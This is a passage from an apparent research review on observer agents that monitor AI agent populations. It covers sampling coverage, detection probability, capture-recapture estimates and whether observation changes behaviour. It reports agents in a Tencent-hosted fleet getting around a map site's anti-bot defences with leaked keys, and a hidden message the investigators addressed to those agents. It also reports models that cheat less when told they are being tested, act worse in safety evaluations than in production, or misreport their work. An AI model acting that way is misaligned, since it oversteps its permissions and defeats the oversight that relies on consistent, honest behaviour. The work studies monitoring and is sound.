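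These comparisons are fragile, however, because each condition had only one agent. Although four hundred sessions reveal a lot about that agent, they reveal very little about whether a second one with the same files would behave the same way. The control was also instructed to engage according to its personality file, while the four agents with different models were instructed simply to engage with the platform, so some of the difference between the control and those four may come from the wording of the prompts.

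The researchers measured only their own agents' output, not that of Moltbook's other members. In describing the set-up, they don't mention telling those members, their operators or Moltbook about the experiment. The other agents may well have treated the thirteen agents as ordinary assistants. The study was therefore a field experiment with undisclosed agents, and it shows that a small team can keep thirteen of them running on a live platform for a week.

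### People who joined in

*When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that were already on Moltbook, on The Colony, a forum for longer reflective writing, and on 4claw, an anonymous debating board. The education researchers read posts there every day for a month, kept daily observation logs and sorted the entries into themes. They also used data from Moltbook's API on 167,963 registered agents, 23,980 posts and 232,813 comments, and drew on their own experience as "agent operators and active participants".

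By taking part, the researchers learned firsthand how an operator configures an agent, corrects it and gradually leaves it to itself, which posts alone would not have shown them. This experience informed one of their main claims, that people learn by teaching their agents. In one discussion they followed, agents and operators agreed that an agent should wake its human immediately for matters involving money, safety or irreversible actions, and leave everything else until morning.

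However, Chen and colleagues say that agents in the communities developed learning behaviours "without researcher intervention", which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' active participation. The posts they read as evidence could include some by their own agents. One person coded all the themes, so nobody independently checked what counted as peer learning. The researchers acknowledge the possible bias and say that they marked which claims rest on personal experience. They offer their observations as a source of research questions, not as tested findings, which seems the right way to use them.

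In Gold's terms, they were complete observers of most of the material and participants in some of it. They don't say in their methods section whether they told the other agents, the operators or the platforms about the research. They also don't describe using their agents to collect the observations. People read the posts and took the notes, so the study is participant research by humans who also had agents.

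Journalists have been more open about going undercover, telling their readers afterwards. In *I Infiltrated Moltbook, the AI-Only Social Network Where Humans Aren't Allowed* (2026), Reece Rogers of WIRED described how he registered an account with ChatGPT's help and posted as if he were a bot, without notifying the other accounts on the forum. His visit is good evidence that a person could get in through the entrance meant for agents, but weaker evidence of how agents treat a stranger, because the accounts that replied could also have belonged to people posing as bots.

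### The observer in Minecraft

Google DeepMind has used an observer agent that the people responsible for the agent population knew about. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four agents the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. A fifth agent, the Observer, followed the session without playing. It ran on the same model and had the same general tools as the players.

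The observer's instructions required it to check the players' claims against the record before repeating them, and to report fabricated results or any exploitation of flaws in the evaluation. It had to leave the game unchanged and never influence the players' strategy, but it could step in if a tool broke or the system reached a usage limit. During the run, it published a live report with a progress summary and a log of events it had verified.

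Google DeepMind ran the players, the game server and the Observer, so nobody had to deceive an operator or a platform. It is less clear whether the players knew about the Observer. Their instructions described them as a team of four, and Faldor and colleagues don't mention telling them about a fifth agent. The Observer therefore behaved like Gold's complete observer, even though the researchers had told everyone with authority over the game about it.

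This arrangement also made the Observer's work much easier to check. The server kept every program with its output, all 229 chat messages sent before the win, and a log of deaths and achievements. The Observer reported no exploitation of flaws, and the researchers found no safety incidents when they reviewed the logs. An observer on Moltbook can't be checked against such a record. But even in Minecraft the result would mean more if the researchers had planted a violation to see whether the Observer noticed. The players did make false statements. A second after burning to death, one reported that it was coming back with twelve units of blaze powder, and a teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

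### The fleet on Tencent's cloud

The Swarmchasers investigation began by accident at a hackathon in early October 2026, where a group of people, mostly strangers to one another, were building tools to track rogue agents. They counted which websites the scanning service urlquery visited most and found that Amap, Alibaba's Chinese map service, ranked first for 4 October. The scans led them to temporary online inboxes where agents were collecting results. The group published a preliminary report the same day, while the agents were still running.

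The agents' questions were harmless. In each run, an agent had to find out which entrance to one place, such as a zoo, park or museum, most Amap users navigated to, and what share of them chose it. For Chengdu Zoo, the answer was the north gate, with 71%. A person can read this on Amap's page, but the site's defences against automated visitors blocked the agents, which then tried to get around those defences. Some used access keys that other people had left exposed in public code.

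The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), a Reuters story, reports 2,818 recorded attempts, most of which failed. 钛媒体's *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了*, a detailed Chinese article on the investigation, breaks down 2,372 of the scan reports. In 45%, the agent got no further than an empty map page or a login screen, and another 24% were blank. The investigators saw only five runs retrieve the target figure.

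Eicher and colleagues called the group a fleet rather than a swarm because they found no evidence that its members coordinated in real time. They attributed the agents' similar behavior to shared goals and probably a shared design. The fleet also worked on more than the map questions, as one inbox still held traces of a task about a cancer statistics site.

#### Making contact

The investigators decided to make contact after a code comment containing the word "fleet" appeared in one of the agents' inboxes. "Fleet" was the investigators' own name for the group, so they took this as a sign that agents were reading the preliminary report, though they could not be sure who had written the comment. They then added a message to the report, addressed to agents and invisible to human readers, offering a data lookup service that the investigators ran with a Claude agent.

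The first request arrived on 7 October, and by the next morning there were about ten. The requests were polite, and most were about the entrances to a particular place. The investigators replied with questions, asking one agent which model it was and whether it was in contact with others. It answered within seven minutes that it was an automated research agent, that its operator was verifying a public detail on Amap, and that nothing sensitive was involved. It did not name its model and ignored the question about other agents.

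The investigators later sent this agent the data it wanted and asked it to run commands that would describe its surroundings. It thanked them and confirmed that the data matched what it had found independently. It said it was running in a restricted sandbox on Tencent's cloud, without direct internet access, and declined to give further details for security reasons.

Other agents responded in much the same way, and most refused to run commands. Some thought they were in an evaluation or benchmark, while others thought they were answering a user's question. One insisted that it was a single session and not part of the fleet under investigation. The agents were more forthcoming when the investigators wrote in Chinese and offered help first. FintecDaily's *腾讯云被曝出现智能体越界事件，偷偷爬了高德11天* (2026) describes one agent that waited 45 minutes for a reply about a park and then found the figure by itself.

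These answers are weak evidence about the fleet as a whole. An agent that sees only its own session would deny belonging to a fleet whether or not there was one. The repeated assurance that nothing sensitive was involved is also doubtful, because other agents in the same fleet were using leaked keys. The investigators suspected that the phrase came from the operator's instructions, in which case the agents were repeating their operator's description of the task. The agents mostly declined when the investigators asked for commands, and these refusals are more reliable evidence because they show how the agents behaved rather than how they described themselves.

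The agents did not know that researchers were running the service, although the invitation was in a report about their own fleet. The investigators didn't notify Tencent before they published, according to 凤凰网's *为了查“公园哪个门人最多”，一批腾讯AI智能体，在高德上折腾了11天* (2026). The service comes close to covert observation because the researchers used an undisclosed agent, but it operated outside the population, dealt only with agents that chose to write, and gave them data they wanted. It was more like Gold's single interview, except that the interviewers hid who they were. Eicher and colleagues believe this was the first time outsiders had communicated with a rogue fleet while it was running.

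#### Whose agents were they?

Several clues pointed to Tencent. All 17 inboxes that the investigators could examine by 5 October came from Tencent Cloud servers in Hong Kong. Requests sent directly by the agents' code carried the name of an intermediary server, "hysandbox-ats", and in August Tencent had obtained a security certificate for web addresses under hysandbox.tencent-cloud.com. "HY" is the prefix that Tencent uses for Hunyuan, its family of AI models. The certificate is the strongest clue because it ties the name to Tencent itself, whereas a customer could have rented the servers.

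The agent's remark that it was running in Tencent's sandbox is weaker evidence than it seems. The agent may have learned this from its surroundings, but it had found the service through a report on the fleet and could have learned it there instead. The press had also covered the story by then. *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data from rival* (Downing, 2026) had reported the name of the intermediary server about ten hours before the exchange.

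On 16 October, two days after the full report, Tencent said that the agents were part of its evaluation of third-party models and had browsed the web in ways it did not intend. It said that the activity did not come from Hunyuan models and that an internal review had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. Tencent promised tighter network controls and closer monitoring of its agents. Alibaba declined to comment. An unnamed person close to Tencent told the investigators that the work was a temporary project, now finished, by an evaluation team separate from Hunyuan's developers.

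In its reply, Tencent confirms the investigators' attribution and agrees with their finding that the agents did not coordinate. It doesn't say what rules the agents had or whether those rules allowed them to use keys found online. It is also unclear why the fleet continued for four days after the preliminary report, since nobody outside Tencent knows when the company learned of it.

The model behind the agents is also still unidentified. About 19% of the labels that agents attached to their scans contained the word "claude", and some agents told the investigators that they were Claude or were running in Claude Code. The investigators' Claude agent can't have given them this idea, because the first such labels appeared on 30 September, a week before the first contact. Eicher and colleagues still concluded that the agents were probably mistaken. They compared the style of the agents' code with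 that of known models, and the closest matches were Tencent's own Hy4 and the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM.

A model can call itself Claude for reasons unrelated to who built it. For example, the software around it may contain an instruction that begins by telling it that it is Claude Code. Tencent said it was testing third-party models, which is consistent with the model being GLM but not Hy4. Similar style is too weak as evidence to show which it was, and Tencent did not say in its statement which models it was evaluating.

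## How much of the population does an observer see?

An observer agent that keeps to Moltbook's four-hour schedule visits six times a day. If it reads the 50 newest posts each time, it sees 300 posts a day. In early October 2026 the forum had roughly 10,000 new posts a day, according to De Marzo and colleagues, so the observer would see about 3% of new posts. It would also receive every private message that other agents sent it, which a crawler would not.

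Researchers have to calculate coverage separately for agents, messages, channels, periods of time and kinds of event, rather than as a single percentage, because a study can cover one very well and another badly. They also have to decide what total to divide by.

### Which total to divide by

Moltbook reported 1.5 million registered agents in its first week. De Marzo and colleagues counted 184,909 that posted or commented at least once between January and October. A misconfigured database let the cloud security firm Wiz count the people behind the accounts. Its report, *Hacking Moltbook*, gives a figure of about 17,000, or 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit how quickly one person could register accounts, so a short script could add a million.

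De Marzo and colleagues conclude that about 12% of registered agents were active. The true share is probably lower, because they counted active agents over eight months but registered agents only in the first week. Chen and colleagues noted that Moltbook was reporting 2.8 million registered agents by mid-February. Dividing the number of active agents by that figure gives less than 7%. The count of owners also dates from the first week.

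The choice of denominator can change a result by a factor of a hundred. Gautam and colleagues flagged posts from 1,746 agents as prompt injection. These agents made up 0.1% of the 1.5 million registered agents and 1% of the agents that had posted. If each had a different owner, they would belong to about 10% of the 17,000 owners, but if a handful of people ran them all, the share of owners would be close to zero. The share of posts (0.35%) is more useful than any of these for estimating the risk to an agent that reads the feed. A platform that wants to ban the people responsible needs the share of owners, which is the hardest to get.

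Message totals have the same problem. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million Moltbook posts and found that 62.8% were short machine-readable commands, mostly for minting crypto tokens, posted without expecting a reply. Among posts written in ordinary language, 61% received a comment, but the figure for all posts was only 28%, which makes it look as if agents mostly ignore each other. On 9 February, the busiest day, 96% of posts were commands, so an average over that day's posts would mainly describe token minting.

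### Why the Observatory Archive has so few comments

The Observatory Archive by Gautam and colleagues has 1,213,007 comments up to 14 April 2026. Ayan recorded the platform's own total as 14,283,289 on 29 March. The archive therefore has under 9% of the platform's comments, even though it ran for another sixteen days.

The archive seems to have nearly all of the platform's posts. It holds 2,615,098, and the platform reported 2,364,747 on 29 March. If the platform kept adding posts at the archive's median rate for March and April, about 20,400 a day, it would have had roughly 2.7 million by 14 April.

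The difference comes mostly from Moltbook's API. At 50 posts every two minutes, the archive's collector can get up to 36,000 posts a day, more than the forum produced on a normal day. Comments have to be requested separately for each post, and each request returns at most 100. In February, comments beyond the first 100 were also hard to get. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) describes tests in which requests for later comments on busy posts could return the same ones again. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, also found no way to page through deep threads, and went back to 7,243 busy posts to collect them more fully. By the time of the crawl in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), the API supplied a cursor, which marks where the last page ended, so a program could step through a long thread.

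De Marzo and colleagues found that only 0.49% of posts reached or exceeded the limit of 100 comments, but these posts held about 62% of all comments.

The archive also started late. Gautam and colleagues began collecting comments on 2 February, six days after the launch, and the peak came on 5 February. Only 23.8% of the posts listed as having at least one comment have any in the archive. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes a crawl that covered only the first twelve days but collected more comments than the archive did in 78 days.

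| Source of the count | Period from 27 January 2026 | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Moltbook Files* | to 7 February | 232,497 | 2,202,950 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | to 9 March | 1,312,238 | 6,706,016 |
| Ayan | to 29 March | 2,194,643 | 11,248,895 |
| Moltbook's own counter | to 29 March | 2,364,747 | 14,283,289 |
| Gautam and colleagues | to 14 April | 2,615,098 | 1,213,007 |
| De Marzo and colleagues | to 6 October | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 |

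Outsiders can't audit Moltbook's counter, and it may be inaccurate. The number of registered agents was easy to inflate, and until 1 February anyone could alter posts in the database, as Wiz demonstrated on a live post. The comment total may also include comments that the site has since deleted. But the archive is missing most comments even if the counter is wrong, because Ayan retrieved 11.25 million comments and the archive has under 11% of that number too.

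It is less clear how much the missing comments matter. De Marzo and colleagues found that bots had flooded 33,578 posts with about 10 million comments, roughly half of everything they had stored. These posts often had suspiciously regular comment counts, such as 505 or 1,005. A crawler that missed most of Moltbook's comments may therefore have missed a lot of spam, and its coverage of ordinary conversation could be higher or lower than 9%.

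Gautam and colleagues estimate that they captured fewer than 10% of the posts from 9 February, but this doesn't fit their published data. Their archive has 371,085 posts for that day. If those were under a tenth of the total, Moltbook would have had more than 3.7 million new posts in one day, but its counter showed 2.4 million for the first two months. Ayan's crawl has 371,221 posts for the same day, 136 more than the archive. The estimate probably describes what the two-minute polling could catch at the time, and the collector must have picked up the rest some other way.

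The archive is good for studying posts but poor for studying who replies to whom. Suppose two agents have each replied to the other once, and a crawler has a 9% chance of recording any comment. The chance that it records both replies is 0.8%, so nearly all such exchanges will look one-sided or be missing. Dividing by 0.09 wouldn't correct for this, because the archive isn't a random sample.

### Other channels and other dates

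The database that Wiz found open in Moltbook's first week contained 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which included passwords for other services. That is very few compared with millions of comments, but a researcher looking for agents that coordinate in secret would want to read the private conversations first.

Channels can be hard to observe even for someone who runs the server. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) built software through which several agents shared documents, and logged every document an agent fetched. Within a single step of work, the log accounted for only 26.1% of the documents agents drew on. This figure was low because the time window was short, and an agent may have fetched the other documents earlier and still have them in its context. When Khan counted everything an agent had fetched during the whole session, the figure rose to 99.8% of the documents agents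 reported using. That figure was too high because it relied on the agents' own reports. An AI judge found that 32% of the reported uses were false, and a human annotator found 49%, so Khan puts the real coverage below 70%.

Coverage also varies over time, because many researchers arrive when a platform is new and then leave. *MoltNet* (2026) combines ten public crawls of Moltbook. Eight cover 30 January, but only one covers 12 to 28 February, the archive with so few comments.

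The posts an observer can collect from a given day depend on when they crawl. Chen and colleagues crawled Moltbook twice in February, and between the crawls the site deleted 57,093 of the posts they had already saved, most of them spam. Someone who started after the deletions would have concluded that agents seldom post spam, and someone with only the first crawl would not have known that the site removes it. On 16 February Chen and colleagues could retrieve 236,104 posts in total, while Ayan's later crawl has more than that for 9 February alone. Either the API hid many posts for a time or the earlier crawl ended before collecting them all.

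### The chance of catching an event

For a rare event, such as one agent persuading another to leak a password, the useful measure is the detection probability. This is the chance that the observer records the event multiplied by the chance that it recognises the event once recorded. An observer that stores 85% of posts and recognises 60% of the leaks in them has a detection probability of 51%.

Several observers do better than one. If each has a probability p of catching an event, the chance that one of them misses it is 1 − p, and the chance that all k miss it is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one catches it is therefore

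1 − (1 − p)^k.

Ten observers that each have a 1% chance will together catch 9.6% of events. It takes 299 of them to reach 95%.

This formula assumes that the observers' chances are independent and that every event is equally easy to catch. Neither is likely on a forum. Suppose half the events happen in the general community, where each observer has a 2% chance of catching them, and the other half happen in small communities that no observer reads. The average chance is still 1%, and ten observers would catch about 9%, almost what the formula predicts. But 300 observers would catch 50%, not 95%, and adding more would hardly help. If copies of the same observer all stay in the general community because of their language model, as happened with two models in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, a hundred copies would miss the same communities as one. Researchers would gain more by sending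 a few observers to different communities.

### Estimating what nobody saw

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two incomplete samples. Ecologists use it when they can't see every animal, and statisticians also use it for human populations. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies a modern version to deaths in the Gaza conflict.

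Suppose two observer agents each keep a list of the agents they meet. The first list has 400 names, the second has 300, and 60 names are on both. The first observer has met 60 of the second's 300 agents, or 20%. If those 300 are typical, the first observer has met 20% of the whole population, so the population is about 400 / 0.2 = 2,000. This simple estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small. A correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman, in which n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the overlap, reduces the error:

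N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

Here it gives 401 × 301 / 61 − 1, or about 1,978. The usual 95% interval runs from about 1,570 to 2,380. The two observers met 640 different agents between them, so they would have missed roughly two thirds of the population.

The estimate depends on the assumption that being on one list doesn't make an agent more or less likely to be on the other. On a forum, an agent on one list is usually more likely to be on the other, because every observer tends to meet the agents that post most. Suppose the true population is 2,000 agents, of which 400 are very active. The first observer meets 60% of the active agents and 10% of the quiet ones, or 400 in total. The second meets 45% and 7.5%, or 300 in total. The lists are as long as before, but now about 120 names are on both, and Chapman's formula gives 997, about half the true number. The error can't be detected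 from the two lists alone. Neither observer can meet agents that only read and never post, so the method leaves them out entirely.

The estimate can also be too high because the overlap between the two observers is too small. This happens if one observer reads only the philosophy community and the other reads only the trading community, or if an agent changes its name and the researchers fail to match the two accounts. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives an example from mathematics, where one program looked for citations by label and another by name. Writers tend to use one or the other, so the overlap was small for reasons unrelated to how many citations both programs had missed.

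Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture by replaying recorded agent sessions while a separate ledger counted every action, so the true total was known. In the main condition, he shut down the programs that forward log entries and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later, so that the logs lost records much as they might in a real outage. Each run had between 316 and 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them were missing from every log.

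Theodoro compared three records: a log written on the agents' side, a log written by the server that received their requests, and the end state, meaning whatever had visibly changed by the end of the run, including messages sent out. He merged the two logs into one list and used the end state as the other. His 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. He had set aside another 23 runs because of technical faults. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300, too few to show that the method meets his target of 90%. Chapman's estimate on the same two lists was about as accurate, but its interval was narrower and contained the true number in only 250 runs.

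The result was much worse when Theodoro left out the end state and compared the two logs with each other. The interval then contained the true number of actions in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. The two logs matched closely because the same outage had left the same gap in both.

In other tests Theodoro simulated the losses on complete logs. When the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the end state, the interval contained the true value only 19% of the time, and it was barely wider than before. When the agents ran many actions through a single script that no log broke down into steps, the interval contained the true value 76% of the time. Nothing in the output indicated a problem in either case. Theodoro therefore recommends deciding whether to trust the method by examining how the logs are made, because people can't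 tell from the estimate.

Comparing the crawls of Moltbook is therefore a poor way to measure what they missed, because they all use the same API and so resemble Theodoro's two logs. The close agreement between Ayan and the archive about 9 February is good evidence that both collected nearly everything the API offered for that day, but it is no evidence about posts the API didn't return. A useful second list would have to come from another source, such as the operators' own logs or the records of an observer agent with its own inbox. If a platform numbers its messages consecutively, gaps in the numbers show the losses directly, but Moltbook's comment identifiers don't run in sequence.

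### What it means to see nothing

Researchers often look for a harmful behaviour and don't find it. If they check n agents and none misbehaves, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from setting (1 − r)^n, the chance of finding no misbehaviour if the true rate is r, equal to 5% and solving for r. Khan used the rule after provoking 427,308 conflicts between agents trying to change the same document. None corrupted the document in the way the software was supposed to prevent, so Khan could be 95% confident that the rate of such corruption was below about 7 in a million.

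For 8,800 agents with no misbehaviour, the rule gives 0.03%. But it assumes the agents are independent, and on Moltbook one person may run dozens of agents with almost the same instructions. If one of them never leaks a password, the others probably won't either, so checking them too adds little information.

Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (g − 1)ρ, where g is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. The correlation is 0 if agents with the same operator are no more alike than agents with different operators, and 1 if agents with the same operator always behave identically. With groups of 88 and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 44.5. The 8,800 agents are then equivalent to about 198 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 1.5%. With a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to only 100, one for each operator, and the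 bound is 3%.

Nobody knows the right correlation for Moltbook, and it surely differs from one behaviour to another. The group size is also uncertain, because the average of 88 includes a huge number of accounts that never posted. Dividing the 185,000 active agents by the 17,000 owners gives about 11 each, and with groups of that size and the same correlation, the bound would be 0.2%. But the groups are very unequal in size, and a few very large ones make a sample less informative than equal groups would. Researchers who can't identify operators should report the bound under several assumptions, not only the most favourable one.

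The rule also assumes that the observer would have noticed any misbehaviour. If it notices only half of the cases, the bound doubles. If it can't recognise the behaviour at all, it learns nothing about how common the behaviour is, however many agents it watches.

### Testing an observer on known events

Researchers can test directly what an observer notices by planting events for it to find. If they plant 40 fake password leaks and the observer reports 30, its detection probability for leaks of that kind is about 75%. They can then use this estimate to correct both their counts and their bounds. The planted events have to resemble the real ones, which is difficult when the concern is behaviour nobody has seen yet.

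*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) comes closest to such a test in production. Wu runs a system of AI agents that writes regular digests and analyses for its user. In earlier work on the system, a person reading the output discovered about 70% of its silent failures, while thousands of automated tests passed. In the worst kind of failure, the system turned the error into fluent, believable text. For example, one agent read an error page and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" that didn't exist.

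Wu built an automated observer to read the output every day. Five fixed rules check for signs of past failures, such as error codes inside an article. If a rule fires, a language model examines the text and must quote the evidence word for word, or the software discards its verdict.

Before testing an observer that reads finished text, Wu checked whether it could have seen each of 24 past incidents. Three were clearly visible to it, five were partly visible, and the other 16 had left nothing to read, for example because a program had failed silently. The observer therefore cannot cover two thirds of the known incidents, however good its rules are. Few studies report this number, and without it readers could easily mistake a high detection rate for good coverage.

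Wu then ran the rules on 14 saved texts:

- They caught all six examples of known failures. When Wu switched off the rule responsible for each one, the observer missed it, which shows that every rule was doing some work.
- They raised no alarm on four sound texts.
- They missed all four examples of a new kind, including a made-up conference acceptance.

The six successes don't show how many future failures the observer would catch, because Wu designed the rules from those incidents. The four misses are more informative, but four is a small sample. Even an observer that catches half of all new failures would miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

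Before the live trial, Wu wrote down when the observer could start to affect quality scores and alert a person, and how to analyse the results. The observer then ran in that mode for 12 recorded days in July and August without raising an alert. The share of alerts that were correct is therefore undefined, and Wu reports it that way, as the plan required. By the rule of three, 12 days without alerts are compatible with a failure on almost one day in four, even for failures that the observer always catches. By 5 October there were 56 more daily records without alerts, which would lower this upper limit to about one day in 23.

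An observer can also report nothing because it is broken. Wu lists ten failures of the observer during the project. For five days it scanned three jobs that had been switched off, while its log recorded success. Another time, the setting that was supposed to make its alerts count had no effect. The tests on saved texts couldn't reveal either problem because they bypass the path by which live text reaches the observer. Planting a known fault in the live output each morning would probably have exposed the first problem within a day.

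Wu could do this safely on his own system. On a public forum, other people's agents would read a planted post and might act on it. Researchers can instead add the test posts to their collected data, but they learn only whether the observer recognises an event, not whether the observer would have recorded it.

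## Does the observer change what it observes?

An observer agent can affect a population in two ways. Other agents may notice signs that someone is watching and behave differently, or they may read the observer's posts and respond as they would to any others. Hiding the purpose of a study may reduce those signs, but the posts still enter other agents' context whether or not anyone knows who wrote them.

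### Telling agents that someone is watching

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates in which four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued for ten rounds about whether AI has consciousness. The prompts differed only in which of five notices about observation they included, and each notice appeared in 20 debates. They mainly measured lexical diversity (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) and how much it rose between the first and last rounds.

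| What the notice told the agents | Rise in lexical diversity | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| You are being monitored and evaluated (no institution named) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI system is auditing you, and no humans are watching | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
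| University researchers are your audience, but nobody is monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

The notice affected lexical diversity overall (p = 0.031), but only the first and last notices in the table differed significantly from each other, by about one standard deviation. The difference between monitoring by researchers and no monitoring, which matters more for an observer, was 4.3 percentage points and could be chance. Agents with an audience wrote messages about 3% longer, a tiny effect but statistically much clearer than the one on lexical diversity. The tone of the messages did not change.

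The data don't support Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's further conclusion that models react more strongly to human observers than to AI ones, which would be good news for anyone using observer agents. The debates with the AI auditor did not differ significantly in lexical diversity from any of the others. The paper also describes the notice used in those debates inconsistently, in one place as monitoring by an AI and in another as a reworded version of the unmonitored condition.

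The paper reports a second run of four of the conditions, whose averages almost exactly matched those of the first. The debates varied enough that the averages of two independent runs of 20 would typically differ by one or two percentage points. Three of the four averages were the same to the first decimal place, so it is doubtful that the runs were independent. The experiment also used only one model, now several releases old, and a topic that invites the model to talk about itself.

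The biggest problem here is that every notice in Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's study mentioned observation, if only to deny it. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) distinguishes a model that has been told it is unwatched, and may doubt it, from one whose context contains nothing about an observer. Covert observation is meant to create the second condition, which the study did not test.

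### How well models recognise a test

Models can often recognise a test without being told. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Because the question raises the possibility of a test, Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measured models' internal activity instead of asking them, and in six models that activity also distinguished test prompts from real ones, with scores above 0.7.

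Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it were separate abilities. Results conflict on how recognition affects behaviour, and they vary a lot between models.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that gave it a tempting opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results come from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice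 calls them very tentative. If they hold up, findings about how one version of a model reacts to observation may not apply to the next.

Anthropic's audits also suggest that awareness of tests is increasing. A judge model found that this awareness had influenced a choice in 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic gave little or no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

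Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks at OpenAI in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in production, although one might expect agents to behave better when they suspect a test. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation was for changed their performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

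This suggests that it may matter more for an observer to hide its research question than to hide that it is doing research. For example, an account that openly belongs to a university but chats about ordinary things might disturb other agents less than an undisclosed research account that keeps asking about passwords.

The mix of models in a population matters too. *Trilemma* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents working for different employees had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. Two DeepSeek models suspected a test in 68% to 74% of cases, while every other model did so in at most a fifth. The suspicious agents deceived others about as often as the rest did, but that comparison included only 41 suspicious cases, enough to rule out a large effect on deception but not a modest one. On a forum where nobody knows which models are behind the accounts,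 a small average reaction could hide a strong one in a minority of agents.

### What concealment removes

Concealing the observer removes any explicit statement that a study is under way, but other cues remain. Moltbook's home page carries the line "Humans welcome to observe", as Chen and colleagues show, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) cites press reports of agents there reflecting on the novelty of being observed. All Moltbook's agents are exposed to this cue, so it shouldn't bias a comparison between two of its communities, but it does make Moltbook a poor guide to how agents behave in a private company chat.

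In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told in their instructions that they were dealing with real users still indicated 15% to 55% of the time that they were being evaluated. Text in the style of an AI researcher raised the figure by 13% to 27% for every model and every set of instructions. A covert observer whose messages read like a questionnaire may therefore be detected even with a perfect persona.

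Before they start, researchers can test whether models would recognize the observer's messages as part of a study. They can mix the planned messages with ordinary forum posts and ask several models which ones come from a study. A score near 0.5 on the scale Li and colleagues use would mean the models can't tell.

An agent that mentions a test hasn't necessarily noticed the observer. Tencent says that the agents on its cloud that suspected an evaluation were right, but that the evaluation was its own and had begun before the Swarmchasers investigators made contact.

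Nobody appears to have placed disclosed and undisclosed observer agents in the same live population and compared the results, so it is unclear how much of an advantage covert observation has over open observation. This also matters ethically, because the usual justification for hiding a study is that disclosure would spoil it.

### Posts that lead to more posts

Suppose that each post on a forum, counting comments as posts, prompts 0.6 further posts on average. An observer that writes 100 posts will prompt 60. Those 60 prompt 36 more, the 36 prompt about 22, and so on. If N is the number of observer posts and r is the average number that each post prompts, the expected total is

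N + Nr + Nr² + … = N / (1 − r),

as long as r is below 1. Here it is 100 / 0.4 = 250, counting the observer's own 100. Researchers who delete their own posts from the data before analysing it, as they should, would still have 150 posts that would not exist without them.

The total depends heavily on r. It is 500 when r is 0.8 and 1,000 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the formula gives no finite total, and only the agents' limited time and the forum's limits would stop the growth.

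Public records give a rough estimate of r. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) counted 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments on Moltbook over nine days. If every comment responds to one earlier post or comment, each post or comment drew an average of 345,580 / 483,065, or about 0.72, comments. Chen and colleagues found 1.7 comments per post three weeks after launch, which gives 0.63 by the same calculation.

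These figures don't measure the causal r used in the formula. An agent that wakes up every four hours and comments on the observer's post might otherwise have commented on someone else's. In that case the observer changes what the agent writes about but not how much it writes, and the causal r is lower than the comment counts suggest. It could also be higher, because a post may inspire new posts that aren't replies to it. The number of replies per post also varies widely around the average. Many posts get none, while a single accusation in Microsoft's red-teaming exercise drew 299 comments.

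The effect of the extra posts depends on where they appear. An extra 250 posts would hardly be noticeable across all of Moltbook, but they could make up most of the conversation in a small community with 300 posts a week. The observer's own records are affected more than the site as a whole, because it reads the threads it has joined, and its private messages may be almost entirely replies to things it said.

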